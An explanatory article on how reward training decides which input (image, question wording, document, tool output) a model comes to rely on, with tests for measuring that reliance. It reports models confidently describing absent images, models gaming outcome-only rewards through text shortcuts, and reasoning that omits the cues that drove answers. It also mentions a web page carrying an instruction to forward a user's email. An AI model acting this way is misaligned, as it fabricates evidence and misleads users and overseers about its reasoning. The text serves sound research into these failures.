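# Which Input Channel a Model Learns to Trust When Reward Can Be Earned from Either

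## What does it mean for reward to be available from two inputs?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for each possible next token from everything supplied so far. Many current models accept pictures as well as text, and many can search for documents or run other software, so a model often has several sources of information for one question. For example, a person might upload a bar chart and ask which month had the highest sales. December is a fair guess from the question alone, since many shops sell most before Christmas. If December is right, guessing and reading the chart carefully give the same answer.

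Developers train models partly by reward, a number that is higher for better answers. When a model can get the correct answer from either of two inputs and earns the same reward both ways, the reward alone does not determine which input the model learns to rely on.

An *input channel* is a source of information a model can use to answer: the text of the question, an image, a retrieved document, the output of a tool, or the knowledge stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The *intended channel* is the one the designers want the answer to depend on, which for the sales question is the chart. A *shortcut* is a rule that earns reward in training without using the intended channel and fails when conditions change. For example, the rule "answer December" would fail for a shop that sells sunscreen.

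The problem comes up in four common pairings:

- Text and image. The model can answer a question about a picture from the picture or from the wording of the question.
- Memory and document. A search system supplies a document, and the model can answer from it or from its *parametric knowledge*, meaning what its weights already hold without any document.
- Guess and tool output. The model calls a calculator or runs some code, then reports either the result or the number it would have written anyway.
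- Instruction and other text. A user's instruction arrives together with web pages, emails or files that may contain instructions of their own. Here the choice of channel decides whose text the model acts on.

### From a judgment to a change in the weights

Each training step starts with a judgment of how good an answer is. An algorithm then works out, for every weight, whether increasing it slightly would make that answer more or less likely, and adjusts all the weights at once to make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. Training methods differ mainly in where the judgment comes from.

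*Preference training* starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a mark from a person or another model on the better one. One use of such pairs is to build a *reward model*, usually a language model with its last layer altered so that it outputs a single score in place of text. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

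$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the preferred answer. The loss is about 0.31 when the preferred answer leads by a point and 1.31 when it trails by a point, and the weights change most on pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly. The trained reward model then scores new answers from a second language model, and reinforcement learning shifts that model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

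*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a separate reward model. Its method, DPO, computes the score from the language model's own probabilities. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model in training and its probability under a frozen reference copy, multiplied by a constant. DPO puts these scores into the same Bradley–Terry formula. A term that depends only on the prompt cancels out in the derivation because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, again with most weight on pairs that the score ranks in the wrong order.

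*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) computes reward without relying on anyone's opinion. It suits problems with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a multiple-choice question. A program extracts the final answer from the model's response, in Lambert's words "regardless of how the model arrived at it", and returns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

A widely used RLVR algorithm is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one question, the program gives them rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, and each answer $i$ receives an *advantage*:

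$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. An answer that beats the group's average has a positive advantage and becomes more likely; one below the average becomes less likely. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the algorithm, all the tokens of an answer share one advantage when the reward rests on the outcome. A sentence of reasoning such as "the December bar is the tallest" therefore gets the same push whether the model took it from the chart or from general knowledge about shops.

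The Chinese company DeepSeek later used GRPO to train a reasoning model, R1-Zero, with sixteen answers per question. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward combined the correctness of the final answer with a check on format. The developers deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could find. This kind of reward is called an *outcome-only reward*. The model's score on a competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the prompt contains two channels, an outcome-only reward also leaves the model free to choose which one to use.

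### No record of the channel

A preference label records which of two answers is better, and a verifiable reward records whether an answer is right. Neither records which input the answer came from. Both answers in a preference pair, and all the answers in a GRPO group, also respond to the same wording and the same image. To tell whether an answer depends on the image, we need to know what would happen if the image were different, but no single comparison of this kind varies the image.

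In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) describe a gap between "what" and "how". The "what" is the pairing of inputs with correct outputs in ordinary training data. The "how" is the cue that should lead from input to output, and they warn that nothing guarantees anyone can recover it from such data.

The update acts on whatever computation produced the answer. If the model used the chart to reach "December", part of the update will tend to go to the weights that process the chart. But changing the weights that process the wording can raise the probability of "December" just as well, and how the update is split between them depends only on how strongly each already affects the output.

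*Process reward models*, which Lambert also describes, score each step of a written solution by whether it is correct. The step "the December bar is the tallest" can therefore be scored as correct even when it began as a guess. A reward can favour a channel if someone designs it to, for instance by checking whether the answer changes when the image does, but the standard methods contain no such check.

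### A chart question, worked through

Suppose a developer trains a model with GRPO on four-option questions about charts. The question writers left a pattern in the wording that points to the right option 90% of the time. Before training, the model reads a chart correctly 40% of the time, and with enough practice it would reach 100%. These numbers are invented, but the calculations based on them follow GRPO.

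Suppose the model starts with no preference between the wording and the chart, so that of its ten answers to each question, five follow the wording and five follow the chart. On nine questions out of ten, the wording points to the right option, so all five wording answers earn the reward, along with two of the five chart answers on average. The mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, which gives each right answer an advantage of about +0.65 and each wrong one about −1.53. On the remaining question, the wording points to a wrong option, so only the two correct chart answers earn the reward, and each has an advantage of +2.

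| | Wording points to the right option (9 questions in 10) | Wording misleads (1 question in 10) | Average over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording answers that are right | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 90% |
| Chart answers that are right | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Mean advantage, wording answers | +0.65 | −0.50 | +0.54 |
| Mean advantage, chart answers | −0.65 | +0.50 | −0.54 |

Reward favours reading the chart on questions where the chart and the wording conflict, but there are too few of these questions to outweigh the others. On average, the update makes answers from the wording more likely, so the next group contains fewer attempts to read the chart and the model gets less practice at it.

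If this continues until all ten answers to every question follow the wording, learning stops. The ten answers are then all right on 90% of questions and all wrong on the rest. In both cases each reward equals the group's mean, so each advantage is zero. Lambert notes more generally that a question the model always or never gets right supplies no gradient, meaning no direction in which to move the weights. The model settles at 90%, although it could have earned 100% by practising chart reading.

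This outcome isn't inevitable. Among the chart answers, the right ones still become more likely relative to the wrong ones, so chart reading improves even while the model attempts it less often. If its accuracy passed 90% before the model stopped attempting it, training would favour it on average. Which channel the model comes to rely on depends on each channel's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the rewarded answer in the training data) and its *availability* (how easily the model can extract and use it at the start). *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) gives evidence that availability can outweigh predictivity.

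If new people write the questions without the old pattern, the wording points to an option unrelated to the chart, and the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 25%, the chance level for four options. The untrained model would have scored 40% by reading the charts.

Experiments on small open models show something similar. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that optimization can strengthen non-visual strategies wherever these are enough to earn reward. In a control run with a grey canvas in place of every training image, a 3-billion-weight model still made about half of its usual gain on geometry questions. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026), Xu trained an 8-billion-weight model on video questions, with nine-tenths of the reward for a correct answer and one-tenth for format. Over only about a dozen training steps, the share of test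 answers that stayed the same after Xu shuffled the video's frames rose from about 0.77 to 0.91. Shuffling is an imperfect test because it leaves each frame intact, and a model could answer properly from a single clear frame. Neither result shows how the largest models behave.

### Answering from the question alone

The problem is older than reward training for language models. In the second half of the 2010s, researchers built networks for visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about a photograph. These networks learned from examples labeled with correct answers rather than from rewards, but a right answer counted the same whether the network used the photograph or only the question.

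Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) showed in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that many questions in the standard dataset could be answered correctly without the image. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. This was partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the photograph, and few people ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture without one. A network that received only the question scored 48% on this dataset, compared with 60% for the best network that also received the image.

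Goyal and colleagues then asked crowd workers to find, for each question, a second, similar photograph that gave a different answer. Someone who cannot see the photographs must get one of the two wrong. The best network, trained on the old data, scored 54% on the new set, a modest drop from 60%. The new set was still somewhat lopsided because workers couldn't find a suitable second photograph for 22% of the questions.

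Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) ran a harsher test in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. They redivided the same photographs and questions so that the common answers to each type of question differed between training and test. For example, "tennis" might be the most common answer to sport questions in training and "skiing" in the test. The best network's accuracy fell from 61% to 34%. A rule that always gave the most common training answer fell from 35% to 8%, which shows that a shortcut can do worse than chance when its cue becomes misleading. The design penalises any use of past frequencies, even when a photograph is unclear and relying on them is sensible, so not all of the network's 27-point drop measures a failure to use the image.

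The problem persists in much larger models. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that frontier models keep on average 70–80% of their benchmark accuracy without images. This partly reflects the benchmarks, since a model may answer from the text when it has no image and still use the image when it has one. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested three recent models without images and found that many of the scores that held up came from giving one constant answer that happened to match a frequent label, as "tennis" did.

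### When the choice of channel matters

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, brought cases like these together with others from medicine, psychology and education. To illustrate the idea, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

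At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues point out that no test on pictures of the same kind can distinguish these rules, and that the network could not have inferred from its data which one people intended. They repeat a similar story about laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish colours well in a maze but were actually smelling the paint.

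While the wording and the chart indicate the same answer, a model that gives that answer is equally accurate whichever it used. The shortcut can reduce accuracy only when they disagree. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

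The two inputs can conflict in each of the four pairings. For example, a company may replace its chief executive after a model's training has ended, so the name the model remembers differs from the one in a retrieved document. A calculator may return a figure far from the model's own guess. A web page that the user wanted summarised may contain an instruction to forward the user's email. The right channel also varies from case to case. A retrieved document can be out of date, and designers may then want the model to rely on its own knowledge.

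A channel can also be missing. If a chart fails to upload, a model that depends on charts has nothing to answer from, so someone may notice the fault, whereas a model that depends on the wording still answers "December" as confidently as before.

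## How can one tell which input a model uses, and which one it learned from?

One can hide a chart, ask a model the same question again and see whether its answer changes. The result gives some evidence about which input the model uses when it answers, but much less about which one it learned from. The model may need the chart to answer even if its improvement in training came from something else, such as practice at arithmetic.

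Whether a model's answer depends on the image at test time is a separate question from whether its improvement came from the images during training. Ye and colleagues' geometry experiment addresses both, because they included a control run on grey canvases and tested each version with and without the real diagrams. The accuracies below are averages over three runs.

| | Tested with real diagrams | Tested with grey canvases |
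|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.5% | 9.0% |
| Trained with real diagrams | 41.3% | 10.9% |
| Trained with grey canvases | 30.0% | 10.4% |

Reading across a row shows which input a model uses. Every version does far worse without the diagrams, so its answers depend on them. To see what a model learned from, read down the first column. The version trained on grey canvases gained 12.5 points, about half of the 23.8 gained by the version trained on diagrams. A model can therefore depend on images at test time even if it improved without them during training.

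The training record can't settle either question. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, prove this for ordinary training on examples with known answers. The lowest loss that a model can reach while ignoring the image exceeds the lowest loss of all by

$$I(A;V\mid Q)=H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)$$

where $A$ is the answer, $V$ the image, $Q$ the question, and $H$ the average uncertainty about the answer given whatever stands after the bar. Take the invented chart questions again, with wording that points to the right option 90% of the time, and suppose the other 10% is spread evenly over the three remaining options. Blind guessing gives a loss of 1.39, perfect chart reading gives 0, and the best possible use of the wording alone gives 0.43. A loss curve that levels off at 0.43 could belong to a model that ignores every chart or to one that reads most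 of them.

### Taking the input away

The simplest check is the *removal test*, which deletes or blanks one channel at test time and compares the model's outputs with and without it. *MIRAGE* applied it to frontier models of late 2025. The researchers wrote 200 open-ended questions about pictures, in 20 categories from chest X-rays to number plates, and sent them with no picture and no hint that one was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing picture or expressed any doubt. On average the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described non-existent pictures more than 60% of the time, a behavior the researchers call a *mirage*. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, reported exactly 98 people in a crowd photograph it had not been given. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for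 most models. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found rates of 57% to 75% across 14 models on 19,004 samples.

A mirage can also be correct, so *MIRAGE* computed accuracy without images as a share of accuracy with them. Across four models and six benchmarks, the average was the 70–80% mentioned earlier. But guessing inflates this ratio. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 60% with images and 50% by guessing at random without them has a ratio of 83%.

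Ye and colleagues correct for this with *chance-corrected blind retention*:

$$\rho_{\text{blind}}=\frac{a_{\text{blind}}-c}{a_{\text{image}}-c}$$

Here $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with the image, and $c$ is the accuracy of random guessing. A value of 0 means that accuracy falls to chance when the image is removed, and 1 means that it doesn't change. The audit covered an untrained 3-billion-weight model on the multiple-choice questions of several benchmarks, including BLINK, which tests visual perception, and MathVerse, a set of math problems with diagrams.

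| | With image | Without image | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMStar | 55.4% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 0.47 | −0.03 |

BLINK and MathVerse have similar raw ratios of accuracy without images to accuracy with them. When chance is subtracted from both scores, the model keeps about a quarter of its above-chance performance without images on BLINK and two-thirds on MathVerse. The same correction lowers some of the frontier results. GPT-5.1 answered 48% of the four-option questions in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level problems, correctly without images and 76% with them. The raw ratio is 63%, and correcting for 25% chance accuracy lowers it to about 45%, which is still high for a test of vision.

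The corrected measure becomes unstable when accuracy with the image is close to chance. BLINK's value of 0.27, for example, has a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.45. The measure also depends on choosing the right chance level. For HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions, it is 0.79 if chance is zero and −0.26 if chance is one half.

If a model still answers correctly after the images are removed, it must be using another channel. High retention is therefore good evidence that the questions leak their answers, but it doesn't show that the model ignores images when it receives them. The result also depends on the prompt's wording. When *MIRAGE* told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, the model's accuracy fell in most categories, so a removal test with that instruction can understate how much the text reveals about the answers.

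One response is to remove questions that models can answer without the image. *MIRAGE* removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly this way, leaving about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. On the remaining microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, down from 61.5% and below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. This is probably because the filter removes questions whose wording points to the right answer and keeps those whose wording misleads, so the filtered benchmark is harder than a neutral test of vision.

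### Damaging part of it

An experimenter can also degrade an image gradually instead of removing it. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) did this with seven open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters in *Seeing without Looking*. Their main benchmark was POPE, a set of questions about whether a named object is in a photograph. When they randomly deleted three-quarters of the image tokens (the units a model converts a picture into), two of the models lost only about three points of accuracy.

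The software that produces the tokens has already mixed information from across the picture, so a quarter of them may still describe most of the scene. Lan and colleagues therefore also damaged the pictures. With three-quarters of the area blacked out, accuracy on POPE fell from 94–98% to 76–81%. With no picture at all it fell to 50–57%, where chance is 50%. So the models do use the image, but much of the information they need remains when most of the picture is blacked out. Removing the image completely doesn't always reduce accuracy to chance. On A-OKVQA, where each question has four options and chance is 25%, the models still scored 38–51% without it.

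A small drop in performance after partial damage to an image has at least three possible explanations: the picture was redundant, a rough impression of the scene was enough, or the wording supplied the missing information. To narrow these down, Lan and colleagues blacked out only the object in question. The models still answered that it was there in 67–94% of cases. The outline of a black shape can reveal the object, and blacking out the whole rectangle around it lowered the figure to 44–84%. Even then, the rest of the scene can suggest the object, as a kitchen suggests a kettle.

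They also compared the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". The gap between them shrank as the evidence disappeared, even where the answer stayed the same. Accuracy changes only when the gap crosses zero, so log-probabilities can reveal reliance that accuracy misses.

### Making the inputs disagree

A *conflict test* keeps both channels but makes them point to different answers. Lan and colleagues replaced the object in the picture with something unrelated and left the question unchanged. The right answer was now always "no", but six models answered "yes" in 27–63% of cases.

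Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, created the conflict themselves. One of their pictures shows a purple eight-sided polygon among other shapes, and the question asks for its colour. They left the polygon purple but added either a written hint or marks in the picture suggesting "red". To be sure that an error came from the hint, they counted only scenes that a model had answered correctly without one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, followed misleading marks in the picture on 44 of 50 such scenes. The newer Qwen3.5-9B did so on 8 of 48.

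The result of a conflict test depends on how strong each cue is. Pairing a bold mark with a small polygon is a different test from pairing a faint mark with a large one, and Rahimiakbar and colleagues warn against using their results to rank images and text. The marks are also part of the image, so a model that follows them is using the image channel but not the evidence the question is about. Conflict tests show only which cue the model follows when the two disagree. In ordinary use the cues mostly agree, and the model may combine them.

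### Changing one fact

*Counterfactual pairs* avoid setting the inputs against each other. The question stays the same, but one fact in the image changes, and the right answer changes with it. In one of Ye and colleagues' scenes, a plot shows eight labelled points, and the model must give the x-coordinate of the lowest one. The lowest point, K8, is at (−1, −1) in one image and (6, −1) in the other, so the right answer changes from −1 to 6.

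A model earns credit for a pair only if it gets both members right. For $N$ pairs,

$$\text{PairAcc}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}C_{j,a}\,C_{j,b}$$

where $C_{j,a}$ is 1 if the answer to the first member of pair $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $C_{j,b}$ does the same for the second. As with Goyal and colleagues' paired photographs, a predictor that ignores the image gives the same answer twice and must get one member wrong. At least one of the two factors is then 0, and so is their product. This holds for every pair, and the total is exactly zero. On single questions the same predictor could score as much as 50%.

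The proof holds only if identical input always produces identical output. A model that chose at random between −1 and 6 would get both members of the pair right a quarter of the time, so the test must use the model's most probable answer rather than a random sample.

Without images, the open model Gemma-3 kept about three-quarters of its accuracy on ordinary free-form questions from a public training set, but scored zero on 600 coordinate pairs. A score above zero on these pairs therefore shows that some answers depend on the image. A low score is harder to interpret, because a model that uses the plot but misreads it also fails. Ye and colleagues built other pairs in which the picture changes but the right answer stays the same, to detect models whose answers shift with any change in the picture.

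### Training without the input

None of these tests shows where an ability came from, because that requires comparing training runs. In *blind training*, the experimenter repeats the training run with the same starting model, questions, reward and number of steps, but removes or blanks every image. The experimenter then gives both trained models the same test with real images. The difference in accuracy is the part of the gain that required images in training, which is 11.3 points in the geometry experiment above. The same control would work for a model that reads documents or tool output.

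Blind training measures what a model can learn without the image. It doesn't prove that the ordinary run learned the shared part that way, since a model with images might have reached the same accuracy by using them. When the questions require the image, a blind run also gets almost no answers right. In Ye and colleagues' coordinate task, its average correctness score was below 0.1% at the start and about 3% after 30 steps. That run lacks both the images and most of the reward, so comparing it with the ordinary run can't separate the effects of the two. Ye and colleagues therefore added a third run that kept the images and the reward but also supplied a caption from which the model could often read the answer.

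### Is a drop only confusion?

The main objection to removal tests is that a question about a picture, sent without the picture, is an unusual input. If accuracy falls, the model may have been relying on the image, or the unusual input may have disrupted it. This problem is well known from research that blanks out parts of an input to see which ones matter. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes how such inputs often fall outside the training distribution and systematically distort the model's predictions. Ahmed and colleagues point out that if the training data contain no examples with missing images, the training loss is the same whatever the model does when an image is missing, so nothing has shaped that behaviour.

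Lan and colleagues gave the models an explicit "unknown" option. Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of pictures heavily obscured by noise but never when there was no picture, even though neither input revealed much about the object.

The objection applies to drops in accuracy. When accuracy survives removal, confusion can't be what produced the right answers. Several designs also meet it for drops:

- *Use another real image.* *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes the general remedy, which is to replace the missing part with something that could plausibly have occurred alongside the rest. Ahmed and colleagues showed each question with its own image, a black one, a wrong image of the same kind, and a wrong image of another kind. Across ten open models before any special training, 45–88% of the replies to the three unsuitable inputs were mirages. Realism has a price, though. A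 second chest X-ray may happen to show what the question asks about, and two human judges disagreed on 46 of 140 same-kind replacements, compared with 13 of 140 black images.
- *Use counterfactual pairs.* Both members are ordinary pictures, so neither is stranger than the other.
- *Edit without changing anything.* For *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), researchers used image-editing software to erase one object from a photograph. As a control, they ran the same software with an instruction to preserve the content. For one 9-billion-weight model that answered before explaining, erasing the object changed 9.4% of answers and the empty edit changed 3.6%. When the model reasoned first, the figures were 13.8% and 8.0%. The edits had a real effect, but without the control more than half of the changes in the second case would have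 looked like reliance on the object.
- *Make the blank familiar.* The grey-trained model in the first table had practised on grey canvases for 100 training steps. It still scored 10.4% with them and 30.0% with real diagrams, which is hard to put down to surprise.

### Looking inside the model

If a model computes differently when it answers without using the picture, the difference might show in its *activations*, the numbers passed between its layers. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for this difference in two open models, with 2 billion and 32 billion weights.

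To get examples of both kinds, they first ran each question with and without its image. If the two replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the reply given with the image mirage-like. If the model said it couldn't answer when the image was missing, they labelled that reply non-mirage-like. They also reworded each question four times, hoping that different wordings would produce different labels and so give a matched pair of replies about the same picture. Then they trained *probes*, which are simple classifiers, to predict the label from the model's activations.

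A linear probe on the main stream of activations between layers, trained on matched pairs, was right 57–75% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier given only the words of the replies was right 45–67% of the time. A probe given the difference between the activations with and without the image reached 71–97%, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The label comes from comparing the replies with and without the image, so the probe's input contains much of the information that defined the label.

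The labels may also be wrong, since a model can use a picture and still reach the answer it would have guessed without it. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that mirages come in two forms: answers taken straight from the text and answers based on a false picture the model builds internally. They describe their evidence as correlational. For now, probes of this kind can't establish which input produced a particular answer.

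### Why not read the model's reasoning?

A sentence such as "the December bar is the tallest" in a model's written reasoning looks like a report of what the model saw, but it can equally be a guess. *MIRAGE* trained a 3-billion-parameter text-only model on questions about chest X-rays with the images removed. The model beat both the frontier models and the average radiologist on the benchmark's held-out questions, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

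A model's stated reasoning is also a poor guide to what influenced its answer when the image is present. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* measured how much erasing an object from the image changed the probabilities of the answers, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned that object. Across eight open models, the correlation between an object's effect and whether it was mentioned averaged only 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on another when the model reasoned before answering. The averages were somewhat higher, at 0.30 and 0.26, when the model wrote its explanation after answering. About one in eight edits or descriptions was faulty, which would weaken any correlation, but probably not enough to hide a strong one.

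The polygon experiment shows that an explanation can sound honest and still mislead. Of the 44 answers in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the marks in the picture, 40 had reasoning that never mentioned them. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues added a written hint for the same wrong colour, the model chose that colour on 49 of 50 scenes, and all but 6 of those explanations mentioned at least one cue. By that measure, the model was more open, but it also made more errors. In 35 of the 49 cases it named only the written hint, so a reader would have blamed the text and missed the marks in the image.

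Asking for more disclosure didn't reliably help. On 40 matched scenes, telling the model to state the visual evidence and acknowledge any hints cut silent errors from 6 to 0, but the model still chose the wrong colour 39 times.

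## When two inputs are both sufficient, what decides which is learned?

Suppose the wording of a question and the chart beside it each indicate the right answer every time. A model can then earn the same reward from either, but networks trained on data like this rarely rely on both equally. They usually learn to depend on the channel that is easier to use, sometimes even when the harder one is more accurate.

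*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* separates these two influences using artificial data in which each can be adjusted. Every example had a class label and two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. Each number tended to be positive for one class and negative for the other, but noise sometimes gave it the wrong sign. A feature's predictivity is the share of examples in which its sign matches the label. This was fixed at 90% for the core feature and set at or below 90% for the shortcut. Both numbers were then spread across 100 input values, and the shortcut's part was multiplied by as much as 64. The multiplier makes the shortcut's signal larger in the input, which is one form of availability, without adding information about the label.

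Some reliance on the shortcut is sensible here, because two noisy clues are better than one. The researchers therefore compared each network with a *Bayes-optimal classifier*, the rule that makes the fewest errors possible given how the data arose. If the shortcut is 85% predictive and the core feature 90%, that rule weights the core feature about two and a half times as heavily, whatever the multiplier. The measure of bias is

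$$\text{bias}=\text{reliance}_{\text{model}}-\text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

where reliance is how much more closely a classifier's decisions follow the sign of the shortcut than the sign of the core feature, over a grid of 900 test points. A bias of zero means that the network uses the shortcut exactly as much as it deserves.

When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive, and one network reached a bias of 0.53 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Bias grew with the number of layers and was larger in networks with nonlinear units, which can respond to combinations of inputs, than in purely linear ones.

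The same pattern appeared in images. When the colours of a circle and a square each indicated the class, an image network relied more on the larger shape. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network over-relied on it even though its colour was the less reliable clue. In photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, enlarging the bird or removing patches of the background improved accuracy on birds whose background did not match their usual habitat.

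An approximate theory in the same paper, for wide two-layer networks, predicts the direction of the bias but not its size. The prediction depends on the feature's strength in the input multiplied by how far the feature puts each class from the midpoint between the two, measured in units of noise. That distance is 1.28 for a 90% predictive feature and 1.04 for an 85% one, so the less predictive feature should have more influence once its signal is about 1.24 times as strong.

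### Equally accurate cues

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) made the cues equally predictive. In one set of training pictures, an object's colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so any one of them was enough to predict the label. The test pictures mixed the cues in every combination, so the researchers could tell which cue each answer was based on. All three kinds of network tested relied mainly on colour. Two of them followed colour almost perfectly, and their accuracy was no better than chance (one in three) when the test labels were based on any other cue.

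The order was stable across ten random starting points. When the researchers left colour out, size took its place. On photographs of faces, the usual order was ethnicity, then gender, then age.

To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues measured how large a network had to be to memorise the labels for each cue with under 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 adjustable weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even their largest network, with 273,000 weights, could not do it for orientation. They argue that far more settings of a network's weights implement a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. They also took networks that had learned a different cue, randomly altered their weights and resumed training on the ambiguous pictures. The more they changed the weights, the more the networks shifted towards colour.

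Network size is only a proxy for complexity, and the experiment tested only four cues. But it does show that training systematically favors some cues over others even when all are equally predictive.

### The simplest case

A model with two weights is enough to show where such a preference can come from. Let the right answer be a signal $s$, either +1 or −1. Channel A carries the signal at strength $a$, so the model receives $a s$ from it, and channel B carries the same signal at strength $b$. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

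$$\hat{y}=w_A\,a s+w_B\,b s=(c_A+c_B)\,s$$

Here $c_A=a w_A$ and $c_B=b w_B$ are the contributions of the two channels. The answer is exactly right when they add up to 1. Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to its input and to the remaining error:

$$\Delta w_A=\eta\,a\,(1-c_A-c_B),\qquad \Delta w_B=\eta\,b\,(1-c_A-c_B)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Multiplying the first equation by $a$ and the second by $b$ gives the change in the contributions:

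$$\Delta c_A=\eta\,a^2(1-c_A-c_B),\qquad \Delta c_B=\eta\,b^2(1-c_A-c_B)$$

The bracketed term is the same in both, so the contributions grow in the ratio $a^2:b^2$ at every step. The strengths are squared because a stronger input makes its weight grow faster and makes each unit of weight contribute more. With strengths of 3 and 1 and a step size of 0.05, training goes as follows.

| Steps taken | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Remaining error |
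|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.788 | 0.088 | 0.125 |
| End of training | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |

Any pair of contributions that adds up to 1 would fit the data equally well, including 0 and 1. The 90–10 split comes entirely from the starting point and the path gradient descent takes from there. If the channels later disagree, the output has the sign of channel A. If channel A disappears, the output falls from 1 to 0.1, which still has the right sign, so a removal test that counted only right and wrong answers would find no dependence on A. With a little noise, some outputs would have the wrong sign, and the test would detect the dependence.

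### Overshadowing and blocking

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how animals learn which cues predict a reward:

$$\Delta V_i=\alpha_i\,\beta\,\Big(\lambda-\sum_j V_j\Big)$$

$V_i$ is the strength of the association between cue $i$ and the reward, $\alpha_i$ is how noticeable the cue is, $\beta$ is a learning rate that depends on the reward, and $\lambda$ is the maximum association the reward can support. If $\alpha_i$ is the squared strength of a channel, $\beta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is 1, this is the same as the equation for the contributions above. In both equations, all the inputs present share one error, so learning about each input depends on how much of the reward they don't yet predict together.

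Psychologists use the rule to explain *overshadowing*, in which an animal that always meets a faint light together with a loud tone learns little about the light, though it would have learned about the light if it had appeared alone. Similarly, channel B in the linear model would contribute 1 by itself but contributes only 0.1 beside channel A.

In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) produced a strong case of overshadowing in small networks. Their black-and-white images contained two cues to one of three classes: the distribution of scattered dots and a three-symbol code. Networks trained on the symbols alone reached 100% accuracy, but this took about 850 passes through the training data, compared with 95 for the dots alone. Networks trained on both cues scored 96% when tested on images with only dots, but 33%, which is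 chance, on images with only symbols.

*Blocking* depends on the order of training. If an animal first learns that a tone predicts food and is then presented with the tone and a light together, it learns little about the light, because the tone already predicts the food. In the linear model, training on channel A alone brings its contribution to 1, so the error is already zero when channel B is added, and further training changes neither weight.

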